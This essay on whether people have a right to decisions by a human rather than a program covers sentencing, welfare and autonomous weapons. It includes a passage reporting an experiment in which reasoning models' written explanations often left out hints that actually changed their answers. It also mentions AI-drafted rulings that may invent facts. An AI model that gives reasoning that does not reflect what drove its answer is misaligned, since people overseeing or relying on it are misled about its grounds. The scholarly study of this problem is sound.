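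Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon with two soldiers, a racist who hates the people he is fighting and is glad to kill them, and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Both obey the laws of war and shoot only legitimate targets, yet most people would be uneasy about sending either of them. Purves and colleagues think this is because neither man acts for the right reasons. The weapon resembles the sociopath, since it cannot treat anything as a reason. They accept that a few sociopaths will always get into an army because they are hard to screen out, but think a policy of deploying large numbers of them would be much worse. Similarly, a court system may have an occasional judge who doesn't care about defendants, but a government that installed a sentencing program would be choosing such a judge on purpose.

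It is less clear why a correct decision made for no reason would wrong the burglar. People usually get what they are owed when others do the right thing, whatever the motive. A debtor who repays a loan only because he fears a lawsuit has still repaid it, and his creditor has no complaint. A cash machine has no reason for handing over €50, but it doesn't wrong the customer.

The racist soldier's victims can complain about his hatred, but a program has no hatred to complain about. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, a reply to Purves and colleagues, argues that a machine that cannot act for bad reasons may be better than soldiers who might. The sociopath is more like the program, but he worries people partly because he might stop obeying the rules when nobody was watching. If we could be certain that he never would, we would worry much less about him.

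The burglar can say that punishment is different from repaying a loan. A fine and a tax may cost a person the same amount, but the fine also condemns him for something he did. If condemnation has to express somebody's judgement, the burglar is not condemned when a program that makes no judgements sends him to prison. The argument is strongest in this form, but the legislators who decided that burglary deserves prison had moral reasons for thinking so. The program applies their scale, so the burglar lacks only someone who had a reason for giving him three years instead of two.

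Purves and colleagues say there is a strong reason not to let machines make life-and-death decisions, but a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They also accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a smart landmine that can spare civilians, because it would choose whom to kill, but not to an ordinary landmine, which makes no such choice. They would weigh the objection against the lives the smart mine would save. Still, it is hard to believe that a soldier has a complaint against the smart mine that he wouldn't have against the ordinary one. The absence of moral reasons may be a defect in how an army or a court acts without wronging the person it acts on.

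### What people need explanations for

An explanation more clearly benefits the person affected by the decision. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. and the state executes him a year later without ever telling him the charge. Her modern example is the Washington, D.C., school system, which in 2009 began using a computer model to decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and belonged to a private company, and the teachers could find nobody to explain their scores.

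Vredenburgh thinks both cases threaten what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to speak up for their interests when officials make rules, to plan their lives around the rules, and to challenge mistakes. The fruit picker who loses her benefits needs all three abilities. If the agency had told her how it proposed to count irregular earnings, she could have objected in advance. Once the rule was in force, she could have kept her payslips or put money aside, and she could now point out the error. These abilities matter most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that hold power over them, such as courts and welfare agencies.

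People who have evidence of unfairness may not recognise it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, realised that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. An applicant whose father was a plumber might have learned the same score and done nothing, because he wouldn't have known why it mattered. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally helps people to meet it.

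She does not think they usually need to know what motivated the official who decided their case. If an agency tells the fruit picker that it averages her income over the year, she can show that the method is wrong without knowing what anyone was thinking. A simple program could print the same explanation with every decision.

Vredenburgh does see an important role for people. Before Indiana automated its welfare system, a claimant who received a notice for "failure to cooperate" could phone her caseworker and find out which signature she had missed, but afterwards she had nobody to call. Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide experts, free of charge, who can explain decisions and help people contest them. Some could be AI systems, though she thinks the case for human experts is stronger where a decision can do serious harm. But the person who explains a decision doesn't have to be the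 one who made it.

Her right could still rule out some programs. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right forbids procedures so opaque that people can't work out how to comply. That might exclude a sentencing program whose workings even its designers can't follow. It would also exclude Josef K.'s court, even though all its officials were human, but would allow a program with clear rules.

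A recent rental case, described by Rubel, Castro and Pham in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, shows how little a human decider may help. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after a 2015 accident left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. The building's manager had a company screen him with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record, although Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him down and could not have told his mother why, because the report gave no details.

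Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo had a claim to information for two reasons. She needed it to act, since she couldn't dispute a charge nobody had described to her. She also needed it to understand her own situation, and people can have this need even when they can no longer change anything. On this view, the court should explain the burglar's sentence to him even if he has no chance of winning an appeal. The argument broadens the right to an explanation, but it doesn't require a human to have made the decision.

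### Explanations that don't match the decision

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks more of an explanation than Vredenburgh does. He thinks it should justify the decision and cite only considerations that led the decider to make it. He gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Researchers discovered that it was relying on whether there was snow in the picture, which may have given the right answer nearly every time but isn't part of what makes an animal a wolf.

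Legal programs can be right in the same way. Lex Machina, which apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses information such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. A company might pay well for its predictions, but if a court used it to decide cases, the losing side could hardly accept as a justification that its law firm usually loses. Afrouzi generalizes this criticism in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even an AI judge that accurately predicted the decisions of good human judges would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that these cannot supply the rationale a valid judicial decision needs.

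Language models have made this problem harder to notice, because they can write a fluent legal justification for almost any result. The American law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. He asks only for reasons that support the decision, even if they aren't the reasons why the AI reached it. Tasioulas calls such an explanation "fool's gold", because the considerations it cites may have had no effect on the outcome.

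A model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out something that changed its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not legal ones, so the figures don't measure how often a current model would misstate its grounds for a criminal sentence.

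Governments have already started to use language models for this kind of work. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would check each draft, then sign or revise it. Critics fear that hurried referees will miss facts the system invented, and that a court may then be unable to correct these errors because it has to defer to the referee on questions of fact.

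Pasquale, an American law professor writing on an Australian public law blog, objects to the risk of errors, but he also argues that officials should in many cases think through the reasons themselves, in response to what the claimant has argued. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions such as fishing licences, as long as people can appeal to a human. He finds support in Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held sacred. The law required a government minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to the representations.

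The case supports Pasquale less than it first appears to. The judges objected that the minister had considered "someone else's view" of the representations, and they would have objected equally to a summary written by his most thoughtful assistant. Parliament had given the decision to the minister, so he had to make it himself. The case doesn't show that claimants have a right to human thought where the law has not given the decision to a particular person.

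Human officials also give reasons that don't match what led to their decisions. Suppose a welfare official dislikes a claimant because of his accent and refuses his claim for that reason. The official writes that two payslips were missing, and sincerely believes that this was why. Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, warns in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (presented at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?*, 2025) that where governments put pressure on courts, even a well-intentioned judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision.

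Tasioulas accepts that judges may fall short of his ideal and that how far they do so needs investigation. But he argues that people interpret each other better than they interpret machines, because they share a human nature. He adds that a human judge could at least live up to the ideal, so it makes sense to hope that she will.

But hidden influences may be easier to find in a program. An investigator can run the same claim a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with an official, who will remember the claim the second time. If the fruit picker mainly needs reasons she can check and a way to expose prejudice, a program that the agency lets outsiders test may serve her better than an official. If she has a right to a decision that the stated reasons actually produced, that would be a right to a sincere decider rather than a human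 one, since the official with the payslips violates it too.

### Who answers for the sentence?

Suppose a program avoids all these problems by applying clear legal rules and accurately reporting how it applied them. Tasioulas thinks the burglar would still lack a judge who can answer for his sentence. A human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to a particular decision as the one it requires. She can make these commitments because she can step back and consider whether she should. A program can't do this, so it can't take responsibility for its decisions. In Tasioulas's view, a litigant who thinks the judge got the case badly wrong may still value that she stands behind her decision.

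Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who prefers algorithms herself but reports that offenders she has worked with want a human judge, even though they know that a human may make more mistakes. He thinks the offenders have a point, because they want a fellow human being to treat them as people who can reason and who deserve an answer. He offers their preference as a sign of a value that a right to a human decision could protect.

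Other philosophers have worried that nobody would be responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn from experience, because their makers and operators cannot fully predict or control them and so may not be to blame for the results. Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, the programmers can say they designed it to make its own choices, and the officer who launched it can say she could not have known what it would do. It makes no sense to punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use a weapon if nobody could fairly take the blame for its killings.

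The usual reply is that people are still to blame. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that responsibility is the crucial question and defend the use of some of these weapons.

The responsibility gap should be easier to close in a courtroom than for weapons. A dog owner can't predict everything her dog will do, but she is to blame if she lets it loose in a playground. Similarly, a justice minister who lets an unpredictable program send people to prison is to blame for taking that risk. Parliament could also make a named official responsible for every wrong sentence, with the power to suspend the program. In any case, a gap in responsibility for mistakes can't explain why the burglar would have a complaint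 about a correct sentence.

Tasioulas agrees that designers and officials remain answerable, but says they are answerable in a different way from a judge. They answer to everybody the program affects for having designed or adopted it, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. If the burglar's sister writes to the justice ministry to ask why he got three years, an official can defend the program and list the factors it used. But unless the official has considered the case, she can't honestly say that she thought three years was right for him.

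The ministry could appoint someone to examine each sentence, change it if necessary and defend it to the prisoner's family. But she would then be making a human decision with advice from a program. If she could not change the sentence, she would only be defending somebody else's policy. So direct answerability, unlike explanation, requires someone to judge the individual case. Of the arguments about reasons and responsibility, the argument from direct answerability comes closest to justifying a right to a human decision.

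Juries are a problem for this view, though. Jurors give no reasons for a verdict and nobody can make them justify it, yet hardly anyone thinks this violates the defendant's rights. Stern suggests that if people accept juries, the trouble with automated decisions may be the absence of the human and moral framework that people associate with justice, rather than the lack of explanation or reciprocity. That is possible, but people may also accept juries because a judge instructs the jurors, the evidence is public and the defendant can appeal. A program could operate with similar safeguards. Judges do give reasons, but their answerability is limited too. If an appeal court halves the burglar's sentence, the judge who imposed it usually keeps her job, and the burglar can't sue her.

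Tasioulas also claims less in his chapter than in his interview with AI2050, where he says that the right to a human decision is a new human right. In the chapter he argues only that answerability is valuable in itself. He leaves open how much answerability should count against more accurate decisions, and expects the answer to vary from one use to another. To show that this value supports a right, Tasioulas would have to show that the burglar's interest in having someone answer directly to him is strong enough to put the court under a duty.

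### The judge as a partner in reasoning

Tasioulas also thinks that a machine cannot provide reciprocity. By this he means that the judge and the person she judges recognise each other as capable of reasoning, and that both reason about the same law. He opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The free doctor questions the patient and his friends, teaches him about his illness and treats him only with his consent. Tasioulas compares the free doctor's consultation to a trial, in which the burglar argues about what the law required of him and the judge shows in her reasons that she took his arguments seriously.

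A language model can also reply to every one of the burglar's arguments, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy judge. Tasioulas would say that this only looks like a conversation, because the model doesn't regard the law as giving it reasons to do anything. He admits that reciprocity can lose its value, for example if the law is grossly unjust. A defendant gains little from discussing a cruel law with the judge who is about to apply it.

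The slave doctor is an awkward example for defenders of a right to a human decision, because he is human and yet neither explains anything to his patients nor converses with them. Tasioulas recognises this, and says that the doctor fails to use an ability that a machine doesn't have. But this means that patients and defendants need a decider who has the ability and uses it.

### A right to a moral agent?

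A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them. Such a being can also answer for a decision and take part in a reasoned exchange, and none of these abilities obviously requires a human body or human parents. An intelligent visitor from another planet who understood the law, cared about justice and accepted blame for its mistakes would meet these demands, while a human judge who was incapable of caring about right and wrong would not. So if the right is grounded in moral agency, the burglar has a right to a decision by a moral agent, whether or not that agent is human.

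The difference would have no practical importance if only humans could be moral agents. Tasioulas argues that neither current AI nor the more powerful systems that the computer scientist Stuart Russell envisages would qualify, since they pursue the goals people give them without assessing whether those goals are worth pursuing. "Human" would then be a convenient approximation of "moral agent", like a minimum voting age, which is clear and easy to apply even though some seventeen-year-olds would vote more sensibly than some adults.

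This approximation could stop working. When Purves and colleagues argued that weapons can't act for reasons, they had in mind machines with narrow skills that could not hold a conversation. Language models can discuss at length whether a goal is worth pursuing. That doesn't show that they care about the answer, but critics can't point to an inability to discuss it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that people who deny that machines can appreciate reasons rely on an outdated picture of AI, and that military robots should be able to respond appropriately to blame. Such robots would be useful, but their response to blame might not show that they understand it. Dogs also change their behaviour when their owners scold them, and few people conclude that they understand why they deserved it.

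If a machine did qualify as a moral agent, the burglar would have no complaint on this ground about being sentenced by it. But the government might find the machine less convenient than expected, because a moral agent can conclude that a sentencing law is unjust and refuse to apply it, as some human judges have done. People might also have obligations to the machine, so the government would have to consider whether it was fair to make it hear cases all night.

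Someone who wants to keep the word "human" could appeal to shared vulnerability. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whose article Jotwell reviews, argue that judgment should be "role-reversible", meaning that those who judge others can be judged themselves. A judge who sends a man to prison knows that a court could do the same to her, whereas a program has no freedom to lose. Pasquale similarly says that an AI lacks the felt, embodied experience that helps a decision-maker understand what a refusal would do to a claimant.

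Vulnerability probably makes some judges more careful. But an official with a large inheritance may never need welfare, and the agency doesn't wrong the fruit picker by letting him decide her claim. An eighty-year-old judge can sentence a young man to forty years, a punishment she couldn't serve herself. If these people may decide, a decider doesn't have to be vulnerable to the same harm as the person in front of them. If the requirement is only that the decider have something to lose, a machine that valued its own continued existence might meet it.

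A right to a specifically human decision might also rest on fellow membership. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, propose that soldiers give up their right not to be targeted only to other human beings. If so, a machine that kills an enemy soldier violates a right that he still has against it. One could say that citizens likewise accept judgement from each other but not from machines. That would give the burglar a right to a human judge even if a machine were a perfect moral agent. But this right depends on the terms on which people are supposed to have accepted judgement, and a defender has to explain why they should insist on those terms. Soldiers who thought that machines would kill fewer of them by mistake might prefer terms that allow machines to target them.

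The membership in question can't be citizenship, since a tourist who commits a burglary abroad faces a judge from another country, and some small states appoint foreign judges to their own courts. Tasioulas also describes a wider reciprocity among human beings as such, but he explains it by their ability to guide their conduct by reasons, which a machine that was a moral agent would share. That leaves membership of the human species, which Susienka raises as a possibility but doesn't defend. Belonging to the same species might matter as belonging to the same family does, since people owe their siblings things they don't owe equally deserving strangers. But family members owe each other help and loyalty, which is why courts don't let a judge sentence her own brother.

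## Do democracy and equal standing require human deciders?

Citizens of a democracy are supposed to govern themselves as equals, and this may be a better reason to want a human judge than the fact that the judge belongs to our species. In the abstract of her talk on OxTalks, Linda Eggert lists democracy third among the possible grounds for a right to a human decision. She describes the right both as part of certain democratic values and as something that helps people exercise them. These are separate claims. Human officials might help a democracy work, for instance because those who meet claimants learn which laws are failing and can tell politicians. The bolder claim is that a country whose courts let a program sentence people would be less democratic for that reason alone, even if every sentence were correct.

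### Juries and votes

The bolder claim seems less strange when one thinks about voting. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher sets out a puzzle from David Estlund. Suppose that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. If good results are what entitle a government to rule, those people should be in charge. Estlund calls this epistocracy and rejects it, because a government has to justify itself with reasons people can understand and accept.

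Many people feel the same way about juries. Three retired judges might make fewer mistakes than twelve people from the electoral roll, but many people would still fiercely oppose replacing the jury with the judges. So the analogy does show that better decisions aren't always a sufficient reason to change who decides.

However, a vote entitles the voter to take part in deciding, while the burglar wants a say in who decides his case. The closest thing to a vote in a courtroom is a seat on the jury. If the state replaced jurors with a program, citizens could complain about losing a share in governing, but that complaint would be theirs, not the defendant's.

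Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) supply the defendant's side of the analogy in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They defend role-reversible judgment partly because it makes a verdict "the result of self-rule". The citizens have imposed a rule on themselves, and in this case it applies to the burglar. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model, and they joke that the law will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

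A bus driver who serves on a jury goes back to her job after the trial and could be a defendant next year, but a welfare official may decide other people's claims for thirty years without ever making one. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) add in *Rule by Automation* that it isn't enough that the decider and the person affected could have swapped places. They imagine a society that picks a few children at random to rule for life, which nobody would call a democracy even though anyone could have been picked.

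The jury analogy therefore supports juries, but it lends little support to having a civil servant read the fruit picker's file. In most courts with juries, it doesn't cover the burglar's sentence either, because a professional judge sets the sentence after the verdict.

Even for juries, there may be other ways to get the same benefits. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles serve further ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. One such end is to stop people from treating others more harshly than they would want to be treated. Although a program has no self-interest to restrain, the legislators who approve it have their own, and they may favor harsh sentences for burglary because few of them expect to commit it.

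### Does the decider outrank the person?

Shany worries that an automated decision seems to rank the machine above the person, which also connects the right with equality. The fruit picker may well feel ranked below the machine when she sees her claim refused on a screen and the official beside it says he can't do anything.

But it is hard to see how the machine itself could outrank her. A traffic light can make a surgeon wait on her way to the hospital, but nobody thinks the light is the surgeon's superior. People of higher rank expect deference, take offence when they don't get it, and enjoy privileges that others lack. A program does none of these things, though the minister who installed it might.

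Shany's premise also applies to human deciders. If deciding someone's fate implies ranking above them, then a judge ranks above a burglar she sentences, who is expected to stand when she enters. Sparks and Jayaram use this kind of worry to argue for taking decisions away from people.

### The argument for rule by automation

Sparks and Jayaram call it "rule by automation" when an automated process replaces officials' discretion in applying the law, whether in issuing traffic tickets or deciding parole. They begin with the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes with her, but he could whenever he liked, so she lives at his mercy. Pettit calls this domination, which occurs when an agent can intentionally interfere in someone's choices and nothing controls how the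 agent uses that power. People are free of it when they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do, but somebody still has to apply them. A police officer who may search anyone under "reasonable suspicion" has considerable choice over whom to stop. Pettit accepts such discretion on four conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and have abuses punished, they must have good grounds for trusting the official, citizens must have equal influence over the law, and the law must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. If these conditions are met and an official's decision goes against someone, Pettit thinks it is just tough luck.

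Sparks and Jayaram doubt that a person whom the police have searched would agree. Because the standard is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer, so the person still depends on what the officer chose to do. Even if the officer meant well, that does not remove the dependence, just as a master's kindness does not. Pettit could reply that a state needs discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram answer that automation now offers an alternative.

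A program has no will, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everybody, and if the rule is public, people can plan around it. People also don't have to please it, which would matter to a claimant who once lost his temper at the welfare office, or to a journalist who has criticised the mayor and now needs a permit from the mayor's staff.

The second half of their argument concerns equality. Social egalitarians object to hierarchies that give some people more power or consideration because of their rank. They accept that officials have more power than other citizens only if the law constrains that power. An official who deliberately misinterprets a rule for his own ends takes power he has no legal right to. A badly designed program may apply the rule incorrectly, but it can't act in bad faith.

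Sparks and Jayaram also borrow the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea that people can have equal influence over a decision by having none, as in a lottery for military service. Kolodny sees a similar advantage in old laws, because the people who made them are dead and can't be anyone's social superiors. A machine can't be a social superior either, so egalitarians should consider it a good choice for applying the law.

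This argument leaves out mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. A program might take two months off the sentence of every burglar with a dying mother, but each of them would then be entitled to the reduction, so it would no longer be mercy. Civic republicans should count that as progress, because a defendant who has to hope for mercy depends on the judge's will. But the same defendant would be worse off under the program if nobody had thought to write a rule for his hardship.

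### Where the discretion goes

Somebody has to design the program, and it may just carry out that person's will. Sparks and Jayaram anticipate this objection, and the first of their two replies is that general rules are an improvement even when the powerful write them. A minister who approves a sentencing scale has never heard of the burglar who will later be sentenced under it, so the minister can't use it to settle a score with him.

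Sparks and Jayaram's second reply is that a program can meet the same conditions as a good law. The people's representatives, or officials they appoint, would have to install it. Citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it could use only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. Sparks and Jayaram say that a bank's loan program could fail all of these conditions and merely encode the bankers' interests. They are defending automation under democratic control, which is only some of the automation people encounter.

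*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) suggests that computerisation gives a great deal of power to the system's designers by moving discretion to them from front-line staff. A caseworker who sees that averaging the fruit picker's income makes no sense might use the picker's actual payslips instead. Once the averaging rule is in the software, caseworkers can't make that exception unless someone redesigns the system. So automation protects a claimant whom the local official dislikes, but it can harm one whose circumstances are unusual.

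It also matters who employs the designers, because voters can't remove a software company as they can a minister. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Democratic Legitimacy in the Relocation of Discretion*, the political scientist Eva Erman compares KROM, which the Swedish public sector developed, with MiDAS, a privatised system in Michigan. She argues that automation can remain democratically legitimate if discretion stays within institutions that answer to the public. When discretion passes to a private vendor, citizens find decisions harder to contest, and agencies, contractors and technicians can each blame the others. The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025) likewise warns that contractors have gained enormous influence over how governments carry out their policies.

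*Digital Domination* (2025) uses the republican idea of freedom to argue that advertising and social media algorithms threaten liberty, because they can influence people without being noticed and people have little power over them. This argument is compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, though their conclusions seem opposed. The algorithms it criticizes serve private companies and would fail the conditions that Sparks and Jayaram set.

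A deeper objection is that domination may not require a dominator. In an example from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, a mugger in a sexist society could overpower any visitor to a park. The authorities would punish him for attacking a man but not for attacking a woman, so male visitors keep their standing as equals, while women lack that standing even when the mugger is not there. By this reasoning, a program that treats seasonal workers as suspects could dominate them without having a will. Sparks and Jayaram concede that republicans who accept this view have no special reason to favour automation. The view also gives republicans no special reason to favour caseworkers, since caseworkers who followed the same rule would leave the seasonal workers with the same low standing.

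Appeals create a different difficulty because letting the fruit picker appeal to an official brings back the official's discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this and suggest that it may be a reason to automate appeals as well. That would be risky if both programs used the same formula, because the second would repeat the first one's mistake, whereas an official could notice that the formula was wrong. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* adds that effective appeals make a system bear some of the consequences of its own errors. This is a good argument for putting a person in charge of appeals, but not for requiring a person to make the original decision.

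### The missing target for blame

Sparks and Jayaram admit that even a perfectly just automated sentence would make most people uneasy, and they try to explain why. When an official judges us, we can blame her in return, and she may mind. In a caste system, by contrast, people at the bottom have no standing to reproach those at the top. Being able to blame officials is therefore part of being their equal, and it gives people some influence over how the law treats them. A program can't feel reproach, and its designer can often say that he didn't foresee the case.

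They compare this with a marriage in which the partners share every decision equally but neither cares whether the other is hurt. Such a marriage seems to lack something important. They aren't sure that citizens need the same concern from their officials, and they note that society isn't like a marriage.

This argument overlaps with the one that a judge should be directly answerable for her sentence, but it depends on blame being able to change what an official does. Some people are much better at using blame than others. A retired headmistress can make a young official ashamed of himself, while a claimant who barely speaks the language may only annoy him. If officials give way to people who know how to reproach them, claimants do not have equal influence, and an egalitarian might reasonably prefer a decider that nobody can shame.

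### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher himself worries about what he calls algocracy, in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how far people can take part in them or understand them. He thinks that legitimate decisions must allow for both participation and understanding, so growing reliance on algorithms threatens their legitimacy. He gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space on a shelf. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's help. A tax agency might similarly begin with a simple program for choosing whom to audit and end up with one that nobody can follow. Danaher thinks that if the state is to treat taxpayers as equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses, so it wouldn't be enough to tell them that it finds likely evaders.

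He doesn't expect human reviewers to solve this, because they may not understand the program either. If experts can understand it, everyone else has to trust the experts, which brings back epistocracy. He also accepts that algorithms may catch more tax evaders and could be less biased than people, so he sees a conflict between values rather than a simple case for getting rid of algorithms.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. People accept unexplained jury verdicts, which supports this reply. In any case, Danaher's argument is aimed at programs that people can't understand. A published formula for calculating benefits could pass his test, and a tribunal of specialists who spoke only in jargon might fail it.

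Erman argues that the legitimacy of automation depends on the kind of decision. In *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, she suggests that programs following fixed rules may be enough for standardised applications, if they are transparent and accountable. Machine learning, which derives its rules from data, is harder to explain to the public. She argues that governments lose legitimacy if they give it complete control over decisions that involve value judgements or have a large effect on society. In an IFFS interview, *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, she describes a sliding scale from legislation, which she can hardly imagine AI doing legitimately, down to administrative decisions.

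Her distinction exposes a problem for rule by automation. Sparks and Jayaram's argument works best for rules simple enough for citizens to check, such as speed limits. A criminal sentence depends on facts that are hard to list in advance, such as whether the burglar returned the ring. A program that could handle such facts would probably rely on machine learning, and citizens would find it much harder to control.

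### What the public can claim and what an applicant can claim

Even if all this shows that the public must keep control of automated decisions, it would not give the fruit picker a claim to a human caseworker. Similarly, a city's residents should control its bus network through their council, but that does not give any passenger a right to a human driver.

The public's claim can count against hers. If voters decide after a proper debate to automate benefits decisions, and keep the power to change their minds, they have governed themselves. A court that ordered the agency to provide caseworkers would be overruling them. Courts should sometimes overrule voters to protect an individual's rights, but those rights then need a basis other than the voters' claim to govern themselves.

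The two claims also belong to different people. The fruit picker can waive her own right by telling the agency that she is happy with the program, but she can't release the agency from its duty to the public. A secret contract with a software company would still be just as undemocratic. A program might also refuse a visa to a foreign student, who has no share in the country's self-government. If the right to a human decision rested on self-government, she would not have it, even though she has less power to protect herself than voters do.

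A defender of a right to a human decision could point out that the right to vote belongs to each individual even though it serves democracy. But a vote gives the voter a share of power over others, while a human decision puts the applicant under the power of a caseworker she usually didn't choose. Democracy more plausibly entitles her to know the rules, to contest how the agency applies them to her, and, if she is a citizen, to take part in making them.

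Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that an AI can't make a decision in the name of the public. This premise could connect the public's claim with the individual's. A vigilante who locked the burglar in a cellar for exactly three years would wrong him, even though the term was correct, because the vigilante had no authority to punish him. If an automated sentence isn't the public's sentence either, the burglar may have the same complaint against the court.

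This is the most promising way to derive an individual right from democracy, but it needs an explanation of why the public can't act through a program that it has authorised. According to an article on Just Security, an American law and policy site, people should choose the principles for distributing resources, but machines will probably apply them better. If parliament fixed a five-year term for some offence, the sentence would come from the public even though the judge had no choice about it. The same seems true of a sentence from a published program that parliament had approved line by line. The comparison is weaker for a program that learned its own rules, because parliament would have approved it without knowing those rules.

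Democracy may also give the state reasons, unrelated to any one applicant, to employ officials. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is studying professional bureaucracy as a check within democratic government, in a project at IFFS, a research institute in Stockholm. If a minister secretly ordered the agency to refuse lawful claims, some of its officials might object or call a newspaper, whereas a program would refuse the claims. But the agency could keep this safeguard by having officials read a random sample of two hundred files a week, which might never include the fruit picker's file.

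Eggert suspects that a right to a human decision might give people "considerably more than we bargained for". If equal standing required a person to decide about the fruit picker's benefits, it might also require a person to calculate her tax bill. Eggert suggests that broader principles of justice may often do better than such a right, which fits the democratic argument well. These principles could require parliament to approve the benefits formula, the agency to consult seasonal workers before adopting it, and an independent body to suspend it if it failed. Such requirements would protect even people who would never think of complaining.

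But they would not give the fruit picker a remedy of her own. If the agency consulted everyone and the program still stopped her payments by mistake, she would need a right of appeal to make the agency reconsider, whatever the public thought of the system as a whole. She could have that right even if a program made the first decision.

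## If a machine decides better, what is lost by letting it decide?

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that predicted which of its water pipes were defective. Residents had pressed the city to put humans back in charge, but the humans turned out to be much worse at finding bad pipes. Huq, who mentions Flint in his 2020 article on the right to a human decision, worries that such a right could entitle people to worse decisions. If the fruit picker is more likely to get her benefits from a program than from an official, insisting on an official may not help her.

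Huq considers whether a right to a human decision could be justified by accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way a state ought to decide, or the wider effects on society. He rejects all four justifications.

### Accuracy and taking part

People who care about accuracy have a reason to want whichever decider makes fewer mistakes. Huq thinks this will often be a program, for tasks that both humans and programs can do. He cites a study of domestic violence defendants which estimated that letting a program choose whom to release could cut the rate of reoffending from 20% to 10%. He also points out that American courts promise a process that keeps mistakes acceptably rare, rather than a correct result in every case. Even proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some innocent people go to prison.

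Mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Huq takes this problem seriously but argues that human deciders wouldn't solve it, because it is partly arithmetical. Suppose 50 of 100 young defendants will reoffend, and 20 of 100 older ones. In each group, a program flags four-fifths of those who will reoffend, and four-fifths of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 young defendants who won't reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 older ones (5%). Engineers could make these rates equal, but only by making the program worse for one group in some other way. A judge who sorted defendants into dangerous and harmless would face the same choice.

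People may also value taking part in a decision whatever its result. Huq looks for this interest in American defendants' constitutional right to represent themselves and doesn't find it. Most defendants have a lawyer speak for them, so he thinks the law mainly protects their choice of lawyer. Self-representation is a poor test, because a right to a human decision concerns who listens. A defendant might be content to stay silent as long as a person hears his lawyer.

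Huq is more persuasive about dignity. An official who ranks a claimant in a few minutes may take a dislike to her, and she has to let a powerful stranger go through her failings. She avoids both if a program decides. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Some claimants would feel the same relief, but others would feel ignored, so this is a better argument for letting claimants choose than for imposing either decider.

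Someone might also want a human to decide because they hope for mercy. Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy. That is true, but a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask somebody who could grant one.

### Catherine Taylor's mistake

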